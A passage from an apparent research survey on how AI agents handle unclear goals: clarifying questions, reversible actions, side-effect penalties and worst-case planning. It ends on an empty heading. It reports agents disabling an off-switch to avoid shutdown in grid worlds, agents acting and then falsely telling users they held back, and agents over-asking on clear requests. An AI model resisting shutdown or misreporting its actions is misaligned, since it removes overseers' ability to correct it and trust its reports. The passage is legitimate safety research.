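When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR asked about half as many questions as before. Neither comparison method cut back much, and the entropy-threshold method asked more than twice as many.

A correction gives the assistant much the same information as a reply to a question, but the user has to write one only if the assistant guessed wrong. REVOIR accounts for this by increasing the value of acting by the expected gain after a correction, multiplied by the chance of a correction. It estimates that chance as one minus the weight of its most likely guess.

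In the folder example, suppose the owner's replies are always right and each one, whether an answer or a correction, takes one unit of her time. Asking first is worth 9.2 − 1 = 8.2. The agent could instead leave the files where they are and tell her so. With probability 0.4 she is content, and the reward is 8. With probability 0.6 she objects and the agent deletes the files, for a reward of 10 − 1 = 9. Acting first is therefore worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.6, slightly more than asking.

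This depends on her noticing the mistake. If she sometimes misses the message and the clutter stays, acting first beats asking only when she catches the mistake more than about 93% of the time. The agent must also be able to change its first action later. If it starts by deleting the files, the expected payoff is −2, and nothing she says afterwards can improve it.

### Household tasks with hidden preferences

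In the second test, ADAPT, an agent prepares meals in a simulated home for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of preferences that the final result satisfies. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B. "Familiar users" are simulated people whose preferences had appeared in the training data or the prompt's examples.

| Method | Familiar users: satisfied | Questions | New users: satisfied | Questions |
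|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 0 | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 9.8 | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 22.2 | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 2.0 | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 58.8% | 2.1 | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model that sees the preferences | 65.5% | 0 | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned model while asking about a fifth as many questions. Without examples, it roughly matched the model that always asked, which asked the user 22 questions. It did this even though it had to ask all its questions before cooking, while the other methods could ask along the way.

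Most of this improvement came from keeping better track of what the user might want. The results in the table come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version, which put weights on whole sets of preferences, used much the same rule for choosing between asking and acting. Without examples, it satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, no better than an ordinary reasoning prompt (36–37%).

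Both tests used simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the trivia test's simulated user with nine people, who agreed with it on whether the answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations. The simulated user was stricter than the people, who rejected only 8 of the 18 final answers it rejected. The method still worked when a fifth of the simulated user's replies were unhelpful remarks such as "Just go with your best guess."

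Like Dong and colleagues' method, REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are worth asking together but not separately.

### Models that notice ambiguity and answer anyway

More reasoning does not necessarily make a model ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with the ordinary reasoning prompt at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its grades improved only slightly and unevenly. They infer that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether it should find out more first.

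Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested separately whether models notice ambiguity and whether they act on it. They gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most of the models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether each question was ambiguous. When told to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. At that rate, a model that can identify 60% of the ambiguous questions asks about at most one in twelve of those it can identify. Models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

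These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent skill was a general tendency to say "ambiguous". Answering straight away isn't always a mistake. If the assistant picks the wrong reading of a trivia question, the user can usually correct it with one more message, and when a mistake is that easy to fix, REVOIR often answers first too.

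Mistakes matter more when an agent can send emails, move money or delete files. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models available by May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change. In the first, the agent has everything it needs and should act. In the second, there is a problem, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always holds back gets no pair completely right.

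On average, the models handled 81% of the should-act tasks correctly but only 59% of the should-not-act tasks. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 did almost exactly as well with a different pattern of errors:

| Model | Acts when it should | Holds back when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
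| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

An agent can fail to act because it is too cautious or because it gets lost in a task with many steps. The second column includes refusals, which count as holding back, so it doesn't measure how often the models ask.

The information gained by asking is more valuable when a mistake would do more damage, so an agent should be more willing to decline or ask when it is about to change something than when it is only writing a report. But on the should-not-act tasks, the models declined or asked at nearly the same rate in both situations, in 63% of the cases that involved changing something and 62% of those that involved only information.

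The timing was often wrong too. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen the evidence in a tool's output. In 115 runs (2.6% of the total), the agent took the action or delivered the report and then told the user that it had held back.

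### How often a deployed agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked for clarification across 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

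A language model sorted a large sample of these stops by their cause. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before acting. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Some of those interruptions may have happened because Claude didn't ask a question it should have, but the counts don't show how many. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

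Users also move from approving actions in advance to correcting them afterwards. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. We would expect this if people learn that most mistakes in code are easy to fix once spotted.

Anthropic has a stated policy of training Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. The policy sets no threshold for how ambiguous a task, or how serious a possible mistake, must be to justify a question.

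### Teaching models to ask

Changing the prompt can help agents decide when to ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that an agent shopping for "a shirt" may be unsure because many shirts look alike or because nobody mentioned a size, and that only the missing size is a reason to ask. Matsnev therefore prompts the agent to report two numbers, its confidence in the next action and its doubt about the request. The agent asks when the doubt passes a threshold.

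Matsnev tested this with five models on household tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail. The F1 score, which is high only if the agent asks about most of the incomplete tasks and few of the complete ones, was 73% higher than with a single confidence number. However, the threshold ignores how serious a mistake would be, which is the weakness described in the previous section.

Other researchers reward models during training for questions that turn out to be useful. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to put questions to the user on behalf of a larger agent. Its reward for a question is

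log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)

where P is the probability that the small model gives to a written description of the user's true goal, adjusted for the description's length. Staying silent earns zero, and a question that only adds clutter to the conversation can earn less than zero. The simulated user reveals a detail only in reply to a specific question. A more generous one would have rewarded vague questions as well.

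Deng and colleagues tested the trained model with five different agents on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. It asked 1.2 questions per task, and the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0%. There were only 50 airline tasks, so a single task changes the airline success rate by two percentage points.

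They also varied the maximum number of questions for one of the agents. Success rose from about 15% to over 21% as the limit increased, then levelled off or fell. They attribute the fall to long exchanges that distract the agent. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because these agents did not use the answers perfectly.

Rewarding useful questions doesn't by itself teach a model when to ask, because the model learns nothing from that reward in conversations where it doesn't ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) therefore combines two rewards. The first is how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer, as estimated by a frozen copy of the model. The second adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. The table shows how leaving out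 either reward affected results on questions about financial tables.

| Rewards besides answer quality | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |
| Usefulness of the reply only | 17% | 4% | 0.736 |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 76% | 17% | 0.744 |
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.683 |

F1 measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one. The usefulness reward improved the questions, and the ambiguity bonus made them more frequent. Freezing the copy also mattered, because when the model being trained scored its own questions, it asked about only 23% of the ambiguous requests and the answer score fell to 0.607.

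An assistant that asks clarifying questions about 26% of clear requests could still be tiresome. Only about 16% of the requests in this data set are ambiguous, so roughly six in ten of its questions would be about clear requests. The bonus is also the same whether a misunderstanding would be trivial or disastrous.

Rewards of this kind can make a model's answers worse. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to ask questions that made a short reference answer more probable, its grades on the trivia test fell to about 0.45, below the 0.495 it scored with no fine-tuning and no questions. They suspect that making a short reference answer more probable has little to do with writing a good full answer.

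### One answer for several readings

An assistant can also skip the question and cover several readings in its answer. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, train a single model to choose between guessing, asking and covering several readings. Its reward is

accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (words in the final answer)

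with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The costs α and β are part of the prompt, so the same model can behave differently for a driver using a voice assistant and for someone at a desk. During training, Berant and colleagues look for the sequence of actions that does best on average over all the readings of a request, because otherwise a lucky guess would look like a good decision. Models that merely had the costs in their prompt failed to adjust to them, even when they reasoned step by step. The trained models did adjust, including to costs that had not come up in training.

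A question is worth asking if it raises expected accuracy by more than α. A longer answer is worth giving if it raises expected accuracy by more than β times the number of extra words. If both would raise it equally, the longer answer is better when β times the number of extra words is less than α.

One of their examples is "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", which could mean the men's team or the women's. Suppose the two readings are equally likely, the second answer takes ten extra words, α is 20 and β is 1. Not counting the words every answer needs, a guess is worth 50, asking is worth 80, and giving both answers is worth 90. With six equally likely readings and fifty extra words, answering all of them is worth 50, while asking is still worth 80. The assistant should therefore answer every reading when there are few and each is quick to answer, but ask when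 there are many and the user can settle the meaning in one reply. If both options are worth less than a guess, it should guess.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues discovered the strength of this third option by accident. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from two films and three television versions, while GPT-5.4-mini named only the star of the 1947 film. Across the whole trivia test, Gemini's long direct answers scored higher than any method that had the same model ask questions. However, the grading did not penalise length, so it favoured answers that covered everything.

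The same approach doesn't transfer directly to actions. An assistant can name five actors in one reply, but an agent cannot both delete the project folder and leave it alone. It can describe both plans and let the owner choose, as Claude Code does when it offers a choice between approaches, but that means asking her a question.

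## Keeping actions reversible until the answer arrives

An agent may have to wait for the owner to answer its question about the folder, or it may be unable to ask but expect clearer instructions later. In either case, it can hedge temporarily by choosing an action it can still change once it knows more.

Suppose the probability of A is 0.95, and the agent can later delete archived files or restore them for the full payoff. Deleting now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Archiving is worth 5.95 if no answer comes. If one comes, the agent deletes the files under A and restores them under B, for an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9. If the chance of an answer is *q*, archiving is worth 5.95 + 3.95*q*, which is more than deleting is worth when *q* is above about 0.65.

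The term 3.95*q* is the option value of archiving, and it is zero if nobody will ever answer. The more confident the agent is in A, the more likely an answer must be to justify waiting. In the first section, the agent deleted the files when the probability of A was 0.9. At that probability, a 28% chance of an answer is enough to make it archive them instead. At 0.99, it needs a 93% chance.

Delay can also reduce the payoff. If deleting the files later is worth 9 instead of 10, because the owner has had to put up with the clutter, archiving is the best choice only if the chance of an answer is above 0.85. If the delay lowers the value by 1.5, archiving is not the best choice even if an answer is certain.

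### The delayed specification game

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model this situation as a game between a person who knows the true reward function and an assistant that has only a probability distribution over reward functions. At a random time *t*, the person reveals the whole function. Until then, the assistant learns nothing about it and cannot affect when it is revealed. One of their examples is an Uber driver between customers, who should wait within easy reach of many likely pickups.

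Once the assistant knows the reward function, it should follow the best policy for it. What remains is to choose an interim policy for the time before. Future rewards count for less through a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Write R̄(s) for the average reward of state s over the hypotheses. Write V̄(s) for the average, over the same hypotheses, of the best total reward the assistant could get starting from s if it knew which one was true. Apart from a constant factor, the value of an interim policy is

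E[Σ γ^i · R̄(s_i) + γ^t · V̄(s_t)]

where Σ adds over the steps i before t, and s_i is the state at step i.

The first term uses only the average reward, for the reason proved in the first section. The second term takes the best result under each hypothesis and then averages, because by then the assistant can choose knowing which hypothesis is right. Free information helps in Good's theorem for the same reason. Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power to achieve a range of goals with a rescaled version of V̄ that leaves out the current step's reward. The best interim policy balances that power against average reward.

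The formula has two limits:

- If the answer never comes, *t* grows without bound and γ^t shrinks to zero. Only average reward counts.
- If the answer comes at step 0, the first sum is empty and the second term depends only on the starting state. Every interim policy is equally good because the assistant never follows it.

Between these limits, one term alone determines what the assistant should do if the other is the same in every state. The assistant should only keep its options open if average reward is the same everywhere, and should only collect average reward if every state leaves it equally able to pursue the possible goals.

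### A fixed chance of an answer at each step

Problems with a hidden reward function are generally hard to solve, but this one becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if the chance of an answer is the same at every step. Call that chance *h*. Turner and colleagues prove that the best interim policy is then the best policy for the reward function

R′(s) = (1 − *h*) · R̄(s) + *h* · V̄(s)

with the discount factor (1 − *h*)γ. A small *h* leaves little except average reward. As *h* approaches 1, the discount factor approaches zero, so the assistant looks barely a step ahead. If the designer knows only that an answer takes 20 steps on average, they recommend setting *h* to 1/20, because a constant chance is the assumption that adds least to what the designer knows.

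To apply this to the folder, suppose the payoffs now accrue every week that the folder stays in a given condition, the probability of A is 0.95, and γ is 0.99. A deleted folder yields an average of 8.5 a week for ever, so its V̄ is 850. An archived folder yields 5.95 in the week the answer arrives and 9.9 a week afterwards, so its V̄ is about 986. The combined rewards are

- deleted: 8.5(1 − *h*) + 850*h*
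- archived: 5.95(1 − *h*) + 986*h*

Archiving is better when the weekly chance of an answer is above about 1.8%. The agent gives up 2.55 for every week it waits, but deleting prematurely loses an average of 1.4 every week after the answer arrives, indefinitely. If the agent is less patient, with a γ of 0.9, the weekly chance must be above 20%.

Because the chance never changes, a week of silence doesn't change the calculation. An agent that finds waiting worthwhile at any point will keep waiting until the answer comes, or forever if the owner has left the company.

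The agent in the game also can't make the answer arrive sooner. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) covers an agent that must choose between two rewards and estimates the value of one of them from noisy observations. Delaying the choice is often optimal when the two are hard to tell apart and the agent loses little by waiting. If the quality of the observations depends on where the agent is, approaching the uncertain reward just to observe it better can be worthwhile, even when that reward currently looks slightly worse.

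### Attainable utility preservation

Computing V̄ requires a list of reward hypotheses, and designers often don't have a good one. A simpler idea is to reward the agent for being able to return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) that this fails when the task needs an irreversible step. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and after that it can't return to its starting state, so it loses no more reward by setting the kitchen on fire.

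Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, measures the size of the change instead. Turner introduced it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer supplies the task reward R and a set of *n* auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things the agent might have to do. For each action *a* in state s, the agent receives

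R(s, a) − (λ/*n*) · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here Q_i(s, a) is the highest total reward the agent could get under auxiliary function *i* after taking action *a*, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent loses reward for any action that makes it much better or much worse at the auxiliary goals than doing nothing would.

The auxiliary functions don't have to resemble the true reward function. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, generated them at random, and five were enough in small grid worlds. Different goals in one environment tend to depend on the same things, so a broken machine hinders most of what anyone might want from a factory.

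The delayed specification game suggests how large the penalty should be. With a fixed chance *h* of an answer, Turner and colleagues show that the best interim policy also maximizes average reward minus

*h*/(1 − *h*) · (V̄ after doing nothing − V̄ now)

The weight on lost ability is about 0.05 when *h* is 0.05 and 1 when *h* is 0.5, so an agent that expects an answer soon should take more care to preserve its options. This expression only partly resembles AUP, because it credits the agent for gaining ability, whereas AUP penalises gains and losses alike. Turner and colleagues also have not derived AUP as a solution to the game.

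### Scores in two grid worlds

The experimenters tested whether AUP does well by the game's standard. In one grid, the direct route to a goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays permanently. In the other, the direct route bumps into a person pacing back and forth. An ordinary agent and an AUP agent each learned to reach the goal without seeing the reward functions that the experimenters would later use to judge them. The experimenters assumed a correction after ten steps. They then calculated the most each agent could still earn under the true reward and added it to what the agent had already earned.

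The true reward was either one of 1,000 random functions, the intended function (1 for being at the goal, −2 for the side effect), or its exact opposite. The discount factor was 0.996, so a reward of 1 at every step forever totals 250.

| AUP agent's score minus ordinary agent's score | Crate | Pacing person |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, mean | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random rewards, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
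| Random rewards, share where AUP was ahead | 78% | 49% |
| Intended reward | 472 | 495 |
| Opposite of the intended reward | −2 | −20 |

The large advantages under the intended reward are unsurprising, since AUP's designers built it to pass tests like these. The last row is more informative because the AUP agent gave up very little even when the true goal was the reverse of the intended one, so it had stayed able to pursue either. On random rewards, it was clearly better in the crate grid but no better than even in the other, and Turner and colleagues cannot explain the difference.

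Turner and colleagues also tested a version of AUP without the absolute value in the penalty. As written, that formula penalizes the agent for gaining ability and rewards it for losing ability, yet the agent behaved exactly like the AUP agent in both grids. The experiments therefore show that AUP's behaviour scores well, but not that the penalty on lost options produces it.

### What to compare an action with

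Preserving options can make an agent interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues reward an agent for being able to reach a randomly chosen goal state after its current task. They note that this gives the agent a reason to take food away from someone who is eating it, because food that has been eaten can't be used in a future task. In the folder example, such an agent might lock out a colleague who is about to delete her own files.

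Their remedy is a baseline, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that it could also have done the task after following the baseline. If the food would have been gone under the baseline, the agent earns nothing for saving it. They prove that when actions have predictable results, this removes the incentive to interfere.

Researchers disagree about when the comparison with an inactive agent should start. If the agent compares its situation with one in which it had been inactive from the beginning, it may undo its own good work. In one of Turner's grid worlds, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks as it would have without the agent. Turner therefore compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues object that this misses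 delayed harm. For example, an agent opens the door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for opening the door, but once the door is open, doing nothing would break the vase anyway, so the agent has no reason to close it. They prefer the comparison from the beginning, despite the conveyor belt problem.

### Stopping before the irreversible step

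AUP adds its penalty to the reward, so a planning agent counts the penalty against every action that leads up to the harmful step. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that this is too cautious for an agent that will learn more along the way. Such an agent should start a useful plan and pause only when the next action would destroy an option.

They therefore leave the reward alone and apply the penalty when the agent picks an action. For each action, they calculate the loss of ability

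Impact(s, a) = E[max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0)]

where E averages over the reward hypotheses r. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) − λ · Impact(s, a). Gains in ability count as zero, since they don't stop the agent from pursuing the true goal.

Deleting the folder loses nothing under A and 28 under B, the difference between 8 and −20. When the probability of A is 0.95, the impact of deleting is 0.05 × 28 = 1.4. Archiving has no impact, because both good outcomes remain available. The agent archives the files, then waits to delete them while 1.4λ exceeds what it loses by waiting another step. The rule has no term for the chance that an answer will come, so the designer has to allow for that chance when choosing λ.

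Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried the rule in a simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into dough and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it can't reverse any of these steps. One source of evidence favours cake and the other favours toast, so the agent should make dough, which both need, and then stop. They compared seven ways of combining the two sources into a set of reward hypotheses. The preference for toast overwhelmed the preference for cake least often with Multitask Inverse Reward Design, a method they propose, and a variant of it. But the agent sometimes did nothing instead of making the dough.

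Whether the agent keeps an option open depends on which hypotheses it takes seriously. In this kitchen, pasta has to be made from flour that hasn't already been turned into dough. When both sources mildly favoured pasta as well, the agent kept the flour only if one of its hypotheses was that pasta was all that mattered. Otherwise it made dough and could no longer make pasta.

### Reversible actions in current agents

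Developers of language-model agents give similar advice without the mathematics. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to favour easily reversible approaches and to minimize the expected irreversible harm from misunderstanding a user. It gives the example of an assistant that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It suggests making a backup before an irreversible step and doing a trial run. When a user asks for old promotional emails to be deleted, the recommended reply offers to archive them instead.

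Reversibility is often a matter of degree. *POLAR* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, scores them from 0 to 1. A call with an exact inverse keeps its full score. If the agent can only compensate for a call's effects, the call loses points according to the damage that remains. A call that is reversible only within limits, such as moving a file to a recycle bin that empties after 30 days, scores zero once the limit has passed. Calls that use something up or have effects outside the system always score zero. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that tools declare how reversible each call is, and it explicitly considers disclosure. An agent that moves the folder to an archive visible to the whole company can move it back, but people who have already read the contents will still know them.

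An agent that knows which actions are reversible may still not seek the answer it needs. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained versions learned to ask when a task didn't make clear which contact the user meant.

### Keeping options open and accepting correction

Turner and colleagues raise the objection to their own result that an agent that values its own power may prevent people who share its environment from correcting it, or may go where they can't easily reach it. Their game can't represent either problem because it assumes that the answer arrives at a time the agent doesn't influence. Outside the game, correction can mean switching the agent off, which stops it from pursuing any goal. Turner proves that under a range of conditions, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid shutdown.

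This is why AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner tested it in a grid world where the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. Staying on would leave the agent much more able to pursue the auxiliary goals than doing nothing would, so AUP treats disabling the switch as a large impact. A version with a perfect model of the environment, looking nine steps ahead, left the switch alone. A version that counted only losses disabled it, because avoiding shutdown takes away none of the agent's abilities. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' rule also counts only losses, so it doesn't protect against this either.

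Penalising gains doesn't always stop an agent from disabling the switch. An AUP agent that learned by trial and error also disabled it, because it compared its options only one step ahead. It could do nothing for one step and still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it immediately seemed to make little difference. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step spent switched on, the penalty was 1 instead of about 250. The agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting it never finished its tasks in the other grids.

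Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, responds by ranking the agent's aims. Deferring to people comes first, followed by keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding impact as AUP does, and finally the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that a lower aim can't outweigh a higher one, so the agent can't justify disabling the switch on the grounds that this would preserve options. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game with an off-switch, an agent following the best policy always waits for the person's decision when it can and leaves the switch working. If the agent has learned these aims imperfectly, the probability of a violation is still bounded, and the bound grows with the errors.

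The ranking also means that the agent never weighs whether an answer is worth waiting for. The first aim gives it 1 for waiting and −1 for acting, whatever the odds and however harmful the delay. The agent would check with the owner before touching any folder, even one it was almost certain she wanted deleted.

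## Planning for the worst plausible reward function

An agent that maximizes expected reward sometimes gambles on the likelier hypothesis, as when it deletes the project folder because the probability of A is 0.95. It can avoid such gambles by giving extra weight to the hypotheses under which a plan would do badly. Three rules do this:

- Maximin picks the policy whose worst result across the hypotheses is best.
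- Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret, or shortfall from the best achievable payoff, is smallest.
- Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average result over the worst share of cases, such as the worst 10%. The agent picks the policy with the highest such average.

| Action | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average over the worst 10% of cases, with probability 0.95 on A |
|---|---|---|---|
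| Delete | −20 | 28 | −5 |
| Leave | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Archive | 5 | 4 | 5.5 |

The worst 10% of cases for deleting are the 5% in which B is true, with a reward of −20, and another 5% in which A is true, with a reward of 10, so their average is −5. Archiving is the best choice under all three rules.

The value of asking a question depends on the agent's decision rule. After a perfect answer the agent gets at least 8, so a maximin agent should accept a penalty of up to 3 for asking. A minimax-regret agent should accept up to 4, because the answer removes all its regret. For an agent that maximizes expected reward, the answer is worth 3.6 when the probability of A is 0.6 but only 1.4 when it is 0.95. The maximin and minimax-regret figures stay at 3 and 4 because those rules ignore probabilities.

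### Maximin or minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer minimax regret because it counts a bad result against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward function. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, under which the owner will be furious whatever happens and every action is worth −50. Maximin now rates all three actions equally, but minimax regret still picks archiving because every action has zero regret under the new hypothesis.

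For the same reason, minimax regret doesn't need a common zero point. In the first section, adding 100 to every payoff under B made a maximin agent delete the files, but it leaves every regret unchanged. The hypotheses still need a common unit. Multiplying B's payoffs by ten makes the largest regret 30 for archiving the files and 10 for leaving them, so the agent leaves them.

Minimax regret also behaves oddly, because adding an action the agent would never take can change its choice. If we add a fourth action worth 40 under A and −1,000 under B, the largest regret becomes 34 for archiving and 30 for deleting, so the agent deletes the files.

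Both rules can also favour randomizing between actions. A maximin agent that archives with probability 8/9 and leaves the files otherwise has an expected payoff of 5.33 under either hypothesis, slightly above 5. A minimax-regret agent does best by deleting with probability 1/29 and archiving otherwise, which lowers its largest expected regret from 4 to 3.86. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that randomizing leaves part of the decision to a random number generator and can be hard to explain to the people affected, such as patients whose treatment is being decided. It might also be hard to explain to an owner why their files were deleted on a 1 in 29 chance.

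### How inverse reward design reads a stated reward

These rules need a set of plausible reward functions. Inverse reward design, a method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, derives such a set from the reward function the designer wrote and the environment she had in mind at the time.

Their reward functions are weighted sums of features, which are measurable properties such as the number of steps spent on grass. Write φ̃ for the average features of the behaviour that the written reward w̃ produces in the training environment. If w* holds the true weights, then w* · φ̃ is how good that behaviour really is. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training:

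P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w* · φ̃)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over the true weights:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β · w* · φ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the agent's prior probability for w*, before it sees the written reward. Z(w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w*) matters because some possible true rewards make almost any behaviour score highly, so a high score under one of them is weak evidence for that reward.

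If the training environment has no lava, the robot spends zero steps on lava whatever reward the designer writes. The lava weight is multiplied by zero in the exponential and in every term of Z, so it drops out. Seeing the written reward therefore doesn't change the agent's beliefs about lava, though it makes its beliefs about grass and dirt more precise.

The same reasoning applies to the project folder. Suppose the owner wrote "delete old files" while looking at a folder of temporary downloads that nobody would need. Deleting those files is right under both A and B, so she would be equally likely to write the rule in either case. If the agent started at even odds about the project folder, it should stay at even odds after reading the rule.

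Computing Z exactly would mean planning a policy for every reward function the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One sums the exponential over a random sample of reward functions. The other is based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. The agent works out how the written reward would make it behave in training, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert.

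To plan, the agent draws a set of reward functions from the posterior, scores each path by the lowest reward that any of them assigns it, and chooses the path with the highest score. Some of the sampled functions penalize lava heavily, so the agent goes around it even though nobody told it that lava was bad.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and about 5% of each test map was lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

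In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer's reward gave lava no meaningful weight. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps lava looked like grass to the first and like the target to the second. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava if the reward happened to rely on the second sensor. Inverse reward design treats reliance on either sensor as equally plausible, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

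In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and instead saw 50 numbers for each cell. The designer's reward came from a model fitted to 1,000 examples each of grass, dirt and target. Across the experiments, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

The advantage depended on how the designer's reward represented the terrain. When the model predicted rewards directly from the 50 numbers, the results were similar to those of the simple versions. When it first classified each cell as grass, dirt or target, every method did worse. The classifier could mistake any lava cell for a target, and the robot had to infer the reward from the classifier's distorted output.

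### What the worst case is measured against

The results also depended on two choices in the planning step. The first was whether to take the worst case once for the whole path or separately at every step. Suppose one sampled reward function gives red ground −10 and blue ground +10, and another gives the reverse. A path that crosses one red cell and one blue cell totals 0 under both functions, so the worst case for the whole path is 0. Taking the worst case at every step gives −20, even though neither reward function gives the path that score.

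The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, but it worked much better in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because the agent has only a limited sample of reward functions. To avoid every dangerous terrain, the step-by-step version needs each terrain to be penalized by at least one sampled function, while the whole-path version needs a single sampled function that penalizes them all.

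The designers' second choice is where to set the zero point. If they shift the features so that one action always scores zero, a maximin agent will pick that action unless another beats it under every hypothesis. In the folder example, making "leave" the zero point changes the payoffs to 10 and −28 for deleting, 0 and 0 for leaving, and 6 and −3 for archiving. The agent now leaves the files where they are.

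Of the three reference points they compared, the average features of behaviour in training worked best. They attribute this to the test maps being so similar to the training map that the robot could usually find a path like those it would have taken in training. Using the starting state as the reference makes an uncertain robot stay put, which may be wise near lava but doesn't work if the robot has to deliver something.

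Their main reservation about worst-case planning is that the robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, including a giant pot of gold. A milder rule takes the average value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible values spread. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can cross a tile of unknown reward or go around it. Based on average rewards, crossing has a value of 8.0 and going around has a value of 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the agent goes around. A smaller multiple would let it cross.

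### BROIL: mixing the average with the worst tail

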